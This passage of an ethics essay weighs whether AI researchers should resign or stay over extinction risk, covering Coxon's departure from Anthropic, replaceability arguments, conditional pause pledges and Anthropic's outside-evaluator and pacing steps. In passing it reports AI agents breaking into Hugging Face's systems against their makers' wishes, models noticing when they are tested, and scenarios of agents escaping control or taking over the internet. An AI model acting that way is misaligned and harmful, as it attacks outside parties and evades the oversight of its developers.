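Before resigning, Coxon raised his concerns with managers and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race" (quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*).

Christopher Kutz defends a demanding version of this idea in *Complicity* (2000). Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and no single airman made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that each was accountable for it because each intentionally joined in. If he is right, an AI researcher is responsible for a model he helps train even if the company would have trained the same model without him.

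Complicity requires a wrong, however, and Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific one. He objected to the AI race itself, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors but expected pressure to make it cut corners. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) describes Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are trying to win the race because they think no rival would be as responsible. If they are right about their rivals, an employee may be helping to make a bad situation less dangerous, which is hard to call complicity. Otherwise, even the safety team shares some of the responsibility, because its work makes the models easier to sell and helps the company recruit.

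So a charge of complicity cannot settle whether an AI company should be in the race. It has more force for someone who, like Coxon, has already concluded that the company should not be.

The other main reason for leaving is freedom to speak. Hinton said that while Google was paying him, he could not talk about safety without thinking about its business, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose his shares to keep the right to criticise. This reason is weaker in Coxon's case, because Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him within hours without having to resign. An Anthropic employee could evidently say that AI might kill everyone, but it would have been much harder to stay at Anthropic while saying, as Coxon did, that the company was not acting responsibly.

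### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a dissatisfied customer or employee can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about a decline in quality, and who would have been the most forceful critics, may leave first. But a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to an engineer who might join a competitor than to one who will stay whatever they do.

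Coxon thinks that this threat already affects the AI companies. At Stanford University in November, he said that they talk about slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving en masse, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His explanation implies that researchers have a good deal of power if they act together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They spoke out but did not leave their jobs, and the petition would have been a much stronger threat if they had also promised to resign together unless their employers met a stated condition.

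Hirschman also saw that exit works badly against a danger nobody can escape. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company will still die if its next model kills everyone. Writing about governments with nuclear weapons, Hirschman suggested that the world might need "a measure of spinelessness" in their more enlightened officials, so that some would still be inside, and influential, when a crisis came. He meant this half-seriously, but it is the best case for staying. It depends on those officials, or researchers, speaking up when the crisis arrives, which is difficult after years of keeping quiet.

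People can also leave first and then speak, as Hinton, Kokotajlo, Coxon, Chughtai and Engels did. Rotblat could not do this when he left Los Alamos in silence in 1944. It is hard to see why anyone who leaves over a danger to the public would stay silent if they were free to speak.

### Whether inventors owe more than later employees

The systems that Coxon helped train build on Hinton's research in the 1980s on training neural networks and Bengio's research around 2000 on language models. If people's obligations grow with their contribution to a danger, Hinton and Bengio would seem to have far greater obligations than Coxon.

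Hinton told the Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is plausible in his case, because other groups were developing similar methods. But today's employees can use the same excuse, so it does little to distinguish them from the inventors.

What they knew is a better guide. Hinton said that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, so he had no reason to see his early research as dangerous. When Coxon took his job at Anthropic in May 2026, both Hinton and Bengio had been warning about extinction for three years. A person who adds to a danger knowingly has more to answer for than someone who did so innocently, even if the innocent person's contribution was much larger. (Rotblat, by contrast, had known from the start that he was working on a weapon.)

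Inventors and employees also owe different things. An employee can stop contributing, but Hinton can't withdraw a method that every AI laboratory uses. The duty an inventor has because of his contribution is therefore mostly to help repair its effects, and Bengio's work at LawZero is the clearest attempt to do so. Hinton and Bengio's fame also gives their warnings more influence than an ordinary employee's. That gives them a further reason to act, because they can do more good, but the same reason would apply equally to a famous scientist who had never worked on AI.

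### What the departures changed

Kokotajlo's refusal had the most definite result, leading OpenAI to drop a clause that had silenced former employees. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop enforcing such clauses and to let staff report dangers anonymously. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law covers much of what the letter asked for, though the letter was one of several influences on it. Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

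The effect of Hinton's resignation is harder to judge. Four weeks after it became public, he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, so Hinton could probably have done so without leaving Google. But his departure made the warning front-page news. Bengio later chaired an international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned after its summit that autumn.

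Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than any of their statements had. It had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Fewer people than that must have read it, since one person can view a post several times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

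Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight, by the Associated Press's count in Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The shares he gave up cannot explain that initial attention, because Axios reported only later that he had left before they vested. Forlini suggests better explanations. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company, which gave people a concrete example of AI acting against its makers' wishes. Many Americans were also already worried about jobs and data centres, and Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic quickly confirmed what he had said. His resignation probably helped too, but these circumstances would have drawn attention to almost any insider who spoke that week.

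Coxon had urged researchers at other AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Some did speak, including Engels, who explained his move to METR on 12 September, and Chughtai, who announced his resignation two days later. Engels had left three weeks before his explanation and Chughtai probably in July, so Coxon may have prompted them to speak but not to resign. Nothing like a mass resignation followed in the next ten weeks.

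Politicians responded quickly. Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already criticized the industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer described a similar proposal as his recent work, so he may have had the bill in mind before Coxon resigned. New York's city council had less of a record on AI. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, where senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified under oath. A city can't do much about a global race, but the council could make executives answer the same questions in public. Coxon told the council that the companies were behaving extremely recklessly and that the most advanced work might need to slow down, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"*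 (2026).

Within a week of Coxon's post, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and other executives backed him. The post may have made it harder for executives to stay silent, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar appeal just before Coxon resigned, and both companies had already paused some work after their models broke into outside systems.

The companies kept growing, and when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Coxon joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable successors. He accused Anthropic of planning to start this as early as 2027, and said that only political action would slow the companies down. The shares closed below the offer price but still valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, which gave little sign that his warning had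 frightened investors away.

### Short tenure and missing details

Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, and a former colleague described him to reporters as a "normal researcher". His criticism of Anthropic therefore deserves less weight than his criticism of OpenAI, where he spent much longer. But four months was enough to see that Anthropic was competing with OpenAI, and to learn that current models often realise when someone is testing them, which he told Axios was "just a daily fact" of the work.

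Forlini's more serious objection is that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down, proposed no law and published no emails showing that executives had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without evidence, and expected this to lead to terrible policy. It is understandable that he didn't publish internal documents, because an ex-employee who does may face a lawsuit, but he could still have said what he wanted the companies or the government to do. He did so in November, when he told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement. That demand would have been more useful in September, when far more people were listening.

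### "Blood money"

Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, which protected him from the charge that he would profit from the company's success, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he had not given that up too. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate the stake if he thought it would change anything. People mocked him online, and a few days later he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

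The shares are poor evidence that he made up his warning. If governments slowed OpenAI down as he wanted, his stake would probably lose value, so he was speaking against his financial interest. Critics who think talk of superhuman AI is good advertising would dispute this, but a former employee calling the company reckless would be unusual advertising. He wasn't a hypocrite either, because he had not told his colleagues to give up their shares.

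Reich's question is much harder to answer if it is about what Coxon owed. He had helped train OpenAI's models and stood to profit from them, and people in that position have a duty from contribution. Doubt about whether a donation would help is a reason to look for a better recipient, but he had given no sign of looking for one.

His promise answers the question, but it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than an unprompted gift would have been, because an insincere person might make the same promise to stop people laughing. Safety organisations can use the money whatever his motives. He has not named the recipients, and OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, so nobody will be able to check for some time whether he has kept his word.

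### Lost influence and less careful replacements

Coxon, too, said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave. He said he might be having more impact if he had stayed to do safety research, and that he might even go back. Ten days later he told AFP that there was probably not enough time left for safety research and that the problem was now political. Kokotajlo, whom he had consulted before resigning, had told him that leaving was right.

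Whether a departure does harm depends heavily on the job. Someone who leaves pre-training stops making models more capable. His replacement may be less worried about extinction, but this matters little if the job offers few chances to act on such worries. A safety researcher's judgement matters far more. If Chughtai's replacement at DeepMind is quicker to accept a reassuring test result, the company may release a model that Chughtai would have questioned. Engels lost less influence than most by leaving, because METR tests AI systems from outside. Chughtai plans to help more people to work on preventing catastrophe. Coxon gave up a pre-training job that he probably ought to have left, but also the chance of a safety job in which he might have done some good.

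The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, badly needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would apparently tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more preference to weigh against the others.

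Williams's example of George the chemist gives an AI researcher a good reason not to build something he considers monstrous, even if a more eager colleague will take his place. The reason is weaker for a researcher whose whole job is to find out whether a model is dangerous, since he can do that without betraying his convictions. Refusing also doesn't fulfil a duty to help others. George would still have to ask what else he could do about chemical weapons, and Coxon, who now plans to work for a non-profit, is still deciding what to do about AI.

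## Executives and researchers who warn and stay

Most insiders who share Coxon's fears have kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10% and added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying*. In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", in a passage Scott Alexander quotes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Ten months later, Altman helped found OpenAI, which he now runs.

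Hubinger gave a probability of extinction by a particular date. Amodei's figure seems to include disasters that leave survivors, and Altman's statement had no number or date. All three can choose where they work and what they say, but Amodei and Altman can also decide, within limits set by their boards and investors, whether their companies train the next model.

### Their reasons for carrying on

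All three can say that if they stopped, others would build the technology anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that authoritarian states must not build it first. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that AI is worth the risk, as long as they believe that powerful AI is coming whatever they do and that the outcome will be better if at least one leading company is careful. But people who act on this belief add to the race. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and the company they started is now its main rival.

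A second reason is that a careful company can change how the others behave, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing on both speed and safety, so its rivals copy both. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, which is the kind of imitation Amodei predicts.

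The third reason is that safety research needs advanced models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but described today's models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. This is a good reason for having built today's models but a much weaker one for building the next, since researchers still have plenty to learn from the current ones. Researchers with access to a model can also study it without working for the company that trains it, although companies have often been slow to give outsiders that access.

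Amodei also expects enormous benefits from AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He would still have this reason for building AI if every rival gave up.

Researchers below executive level gave their own reasons in video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published in late 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Palisade found most of its subjects through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had released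 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The interviews therefore don't show how common Nanda's view is, but his condition for staying is sensible.

### Would a replacement do worse?

Nanda's condition leaves out replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if he refused. On consequences alone, staying is justified only if the risk a person removes, beyond what a replacement would remove, exceeds the risk the person adds, beyond what a replacement would add:

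(risk removed − risk a replacement would remove) > (risk added − risk a replacement would add)

Suppose a safety researcher's tests lower the chance of extinction by 5 in a million, and her replacement's would lower it by 3 in a million. Her work also makes the company's models easier to sell, which raises the chance by 2 in a million, while her less trusted replacement's work would raise it by 1.5. She lowers the chance by 2 more than the replacement would and raises it by only 0.5 more, so she should stay. If the replacement's tests would lower it by 4.8, hers would lower it by only 0.2 more, which is less than the extra 0.5 she adds, so she should leave.

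Suppose a capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more powerful, adds 10 in a million to the risk of catastrophe, and his replacement would add 9. He sometimes talks his managers out of a reckless plan, which lowers the risk by 1 in a million, and the replacement would lower it by 0.5 in the same way. On balance he adds 9 in a million and the replacement would add 8.5, so he should leave.

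The test is harder for talented capabilities researchers to pass than for mediocre ones. Someone no better than the next applicant adds no extra risk, so even a little useful dissent justifies staying. A researcher the company could not replace at all would have to count all 10 against the 1 he removes. AI companies offer very high pay to attract people they think are exceptional, and an employee who accepts it on those terms can't easily claim that anyone could do his job.

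If a company fills the vacancy by hiring from a rival, the rival loses a researcher, and the industry may end up with fewer of them. Where skilled people are scarce, one departure therefore probably has a larger effect than the "someone else would do it" argument implies. What the person does after leaving also matters. If the safety researcher could lower the risk by 2 in a million more than the next-best applicant at METR, that would exceed the net 1.5 in a million she achieves by staying.

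Self-interest can easily distort these estimates because the test compares small differences between uncertain numbers. If the capabilities researcher persuades himself that his replacement would add 9.6 rather than 9, he now adds only 0.4 more than the replacement and removes 0.5 more, so he may stay. This changes one guess by less than 7%, and nobody could prove him wrong. With millions of dollars in shares at stake, he could lean towards the higher figure without being dishonest. He could reduce the bias by asking someone with no stake in the company to make the estimates, and by writing down in advance what would make him leave.

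Hubinger and Nanda have the kind of job that can pass the test. Hubinger also confirmed Coxon's warning from inside the company, which a less outspoken replacement might not have done. But his statement that Anthropic is trying its best may reassure customers and recruits, and his frankness about the danger makes that statement more credible.

Amodei applies the same test to a whole company when he claims that the total risk from AI can be lower with Anthropic than without it. This is harder to judge, because Anthropic's researchers might otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there, or OpenAI might have faced less pressure to hurry. His own resignation would probably change little now, because a co-founder could run the company in much the same way. Whether he uses his position to slow the company down matters more.

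### Why a leader might offer to stop only if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something, such as pause development, if others do the same. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down. Each pair of numbers gives how good an outcome is for A's leaders and then for B's, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
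| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Each company can avoid getting 0 by promising to slow only if the other does, but this works only if each can check what the other is doing. Otherwise B can promise to slow, continue in secret and get 4.

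A leader who believes his own warning should doubt that racing alone is worth 4, because he gains nothing from winning if the winning model kills him. Suppose the danger reduces that value to 2. Each leader now prefers to slow if the other does, and would keep racing only for fear that the other will. A sincere leader should therefore want inspections, including of his own company.

In June 2026, Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* said this would require a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for progress that was too fast, and a body with the authority to call a pause. None of these existed. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog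 Tech Trenches, called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

A pledge whose conditions will never be met does not prove that a company is sincere, because an insincere company could make it too and never have to act on it. But the pledge could still be useful. If every company made it and governments provided the inspectors, the leading companies would have a way out of the race that none of them has alone. The best evidence of a company's sincerity is therefore what it does to bring those conditions about.

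Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another, and that they could simply stop. The table makes stopping look all-or-nothing, but a company with a lead of several months can slow for several weeks without falling behind. The idea also need not involve stopping all work. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced in June, proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research while letting everybody else have access. (Howard does not want a slowdown himself. His point was that people who do want one could start there.)

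It is also unclear whether Amodei would accept a universal pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A universal pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but he would still have his hopes for medicine and his belief that careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, the race explains why he can't stop alone, but it is not his main reason for building AI.

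Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise this. Nanda's promise to leave has the same weakness, since in each case the person who would have to make the sacrifice also decides when it is required.

### From a pause pledge to "pacing"

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 safety policy, which said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The payoff table shows why a company might want this exception. But the old pledge was valuable because it would have applied even when pausing would have hurt the company, and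 rivals and employees now have reason to wonder whether Anthropic will rewrite its next promise too.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to help pace the whole industry, including the signatories' own employers, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to them. Signing carried some risk to their careers but didn't reduce their pay, and an employer could hardly punish more than a thousand signatories. The letter is therefore better evidence of widespread worry inside the companies than of any one signatory's willingness to give up much. Amodei adopted the letter's phrase for his essay in September.

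By then both companies had stopped some work without waiting for a treaty. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

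These pauses are good evidence for Irving's view that a company can slow down alone, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence that the leaders act on forecasts of extinction, because a company whose software has just attacked someone also has to worry about lawsuits and regulators.

Amodei's September essay went beyond fixing particular faults. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

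1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

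Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei describes that step as the key to verifying any later agreement, and it would help prevent the outcome in the payoff table where a company promises to slow down but continues in secret. That made it a sensible place to start for a company that says it can't stop alone.

### What had happened by December 2026

The first step is partly in place. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Two other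 evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have less access.

CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that each company chooses its own reviewers. Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept. That seems fair, though outsiders now have much more access than they had a year ago. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Those assessments will be a better way to judge the scheme than the number of desks.

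The other two steps have barely begun. In late September Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a state newspaper in Beijing attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit what anyone builds.

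On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had caused the delay and that it could last longer. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

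Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, listing it among the risks to its business. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because false statements in a prospectus are legally dangerous. But only Anthropic knows the original date, and it alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company released new models in September and on 9 November, so the delay had not yet interrupted its sales.

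In September Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice by industry standards, but it is only about 12% of the shorter period he named.

Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This is a brief version of what Howard suggested. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own.

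Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI can improve itself, it needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. If Häggström is right that danger may be close, even Amodei's 90-day rule would give researchers only about a year and a half over six generations. Amodei could reply that the trial will show whether such a rule is workable, which legislators would want to know before imposing it on everyone.

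Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety improves, and to have developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI stops at a threshold it can't pass safely. OpenAI has offered to publish a technical measure of its models' progress, which would help outsiders see a threshold coming. However, Altman described the limits as a high-level idea whose details still matter a lot.

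### Pledges of founders' wealth

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI, including damage to civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match them. In 2024 Altman and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, committing to give away most of their fortune.

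None of the founders' pledges appears to be legally binding. The Giving Pledge's organisers call it a moral commitment rather than a contract, and Amodei's essay gave no deadline or list of recipients. However, employees can't take back shares they have already transferred to a charity. Insiders usually can't sell their shares until some months after a company lists, so no one will probably be able to judge how the Anthropic founders are keeping their pledges until well into 2027.

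If they keep their pledges, a founder with 1% of a company worth $1.3 trillion would give away $10.4 billion of his $13 billion and keep $2.6 billion. His pledge weakens the suspicion that he is building AI to get rich, though he still keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar. But it doesn't make him a neutral judge of whether to slow down, because if he expects to do a great deal of good with his shares, he has a respectable reason as well as a selfish one to want them to rise. The pledges also don't require the money to go towards reducing the danger that his company helps to create.

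### The dispute over motive

Critics draw different conclusions from the fact that the people giving these warnings profit from AI. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asks whether the executives are trying to attract investment, but argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes, such as those from data centres and military uses. Ball, in Prospect’s *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, contends that the industry has imposed its story on the public debate so successfully that it now seems to believe it. A Current Affairs article makes the moral argument stated in its title, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

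Alexander replies to people who think the warnings are a trick to raise share prices, distract the public or win rules that shut out competitors. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. Alexander also quotes Altman's warning of February 2015 and notes that many AI researchers with no stake in these companies are just as worried.

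Amodei was already worried in 2013, when he had no product, which is strong evidence that he did not invent his fears to sell one. The evidence is weaker for Altman, who spoke only ten months before founding OpenAI. That June, he joked that AI would probably end the world but there would be "great companies" in the meantime. People can also put a long-held belief to a new use. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and his worry in 2013 does not explain why he chose that date.

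Agreement among outside researchers helps show whether a warning is reasonable, but not whether the executive giving it is sincere. An executive could exaggerate his own fear of something that really is dangerous. Alexander's list of outsiders is also a little generous, since it includes Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent ten years at Google before he began to warn the public.

A company that wanted rules in order to shut out competitors would probably ask Congress for one mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei has instead proposed that states be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Large companies could still afford audits more easily than small ones, but his proposals cover only developers at or near the frontier, few of which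 are small.

None of this answers Lennard, who had set aside the question of sincerity and whose claim is about attention. Researchers have tested part of that claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Lennard may still be right about legislators and newspapers, because legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space.

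Alexander's reply doesn't refute Ball's argument either, because Ball accepts that the industry may be sincere. But his history is doubtful. He himself mentions *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which developed ideas that Bostrom and others had discussed since the 1990s. The companies have certainly spread the story, but they did not invent it. In any case, an argument's origin doesn't determine whether it is sound.

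The claim in Current Affairs' title is the hardest for Amodei and Altman to answer, because it is stronger if they are sincere. If they don't believe that AI could kill everyone, they are misleading the public, but if they do, they are, like Musk, risking other people's lives as well as their own. "It shouldn't exist" could mean that Anthropic ought to shut down or that nobody ought to build such a product. Replaceability may answer the first demand, but only if Anthropic really does lower the total risk. It doesn't answer the second, which calls for a law. Amodei's own proposals go partway towards one because they would let the authorities block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. A regulator who accepted his estimate of 10% to 25% might well use that power against Anthropic.

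## Full-time campaigners, private finances and hunger strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to go much further than Amodei proposes and stop every company from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend, and that one built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They think a treaty could still prevent this. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found the book's central thesis unproven because it rests on open questions.

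Neither man can resign in protest, since his job is to give the warning. Neither builds AI, so they mostly owe a duty of beneficence. Yudkowsky may also have contributed a little to the danger. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the field, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. If so, he did it unintentionally, and more than twenty years of work on the problem is a reasonable way to make up for it.

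Full-time campaigners' working lives already fit their beliefs, so critics ask about their private lives instead. The psychologist Paul Bloom described meeting a computer science professor who had told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged people with similar views to bet money on them.

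### Saving for retirement

Suppose a 45-year-old will have $1.2 million to spend over the rest of her life, and expects to work for 20 more years and then be retired for 20. (The example ignores interest and state pensions.) If she sees no danger, she spends $30,000 every year, which means saving $600,000 for retirement.

She then becomes convinced that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone just before she retires. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much. Her best plan is to spend $40,000 a year while working and half that, $20,000 a year, in retirement, because she has only a 50% chance of living to enjoy it. She still saves $400,000, two-thirds of what she would have saved without the danger.

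| Chance of extinction before retirement | Yearly spending while working | Yearly spending in retirement | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $31,600 | $28,400 | $568,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| 95% | $57,100 | $2,900 | $57,000 |
| 99% | $59,400 | $600 | $12,000 |

At 10%, the belief lowers her savings by about 5%, too little for a critic to detect from her pension. Her savings fall drastically only when she is nearly certain, and even at 95%, someone who especially fears being poor in old age would save more than the table shows. Bloom's question was therefore fair to ask a man who had said 99%, although he might have had an ordinary answer, such as a spouse who disagrees with him or an employer who pays into his pension automatically.

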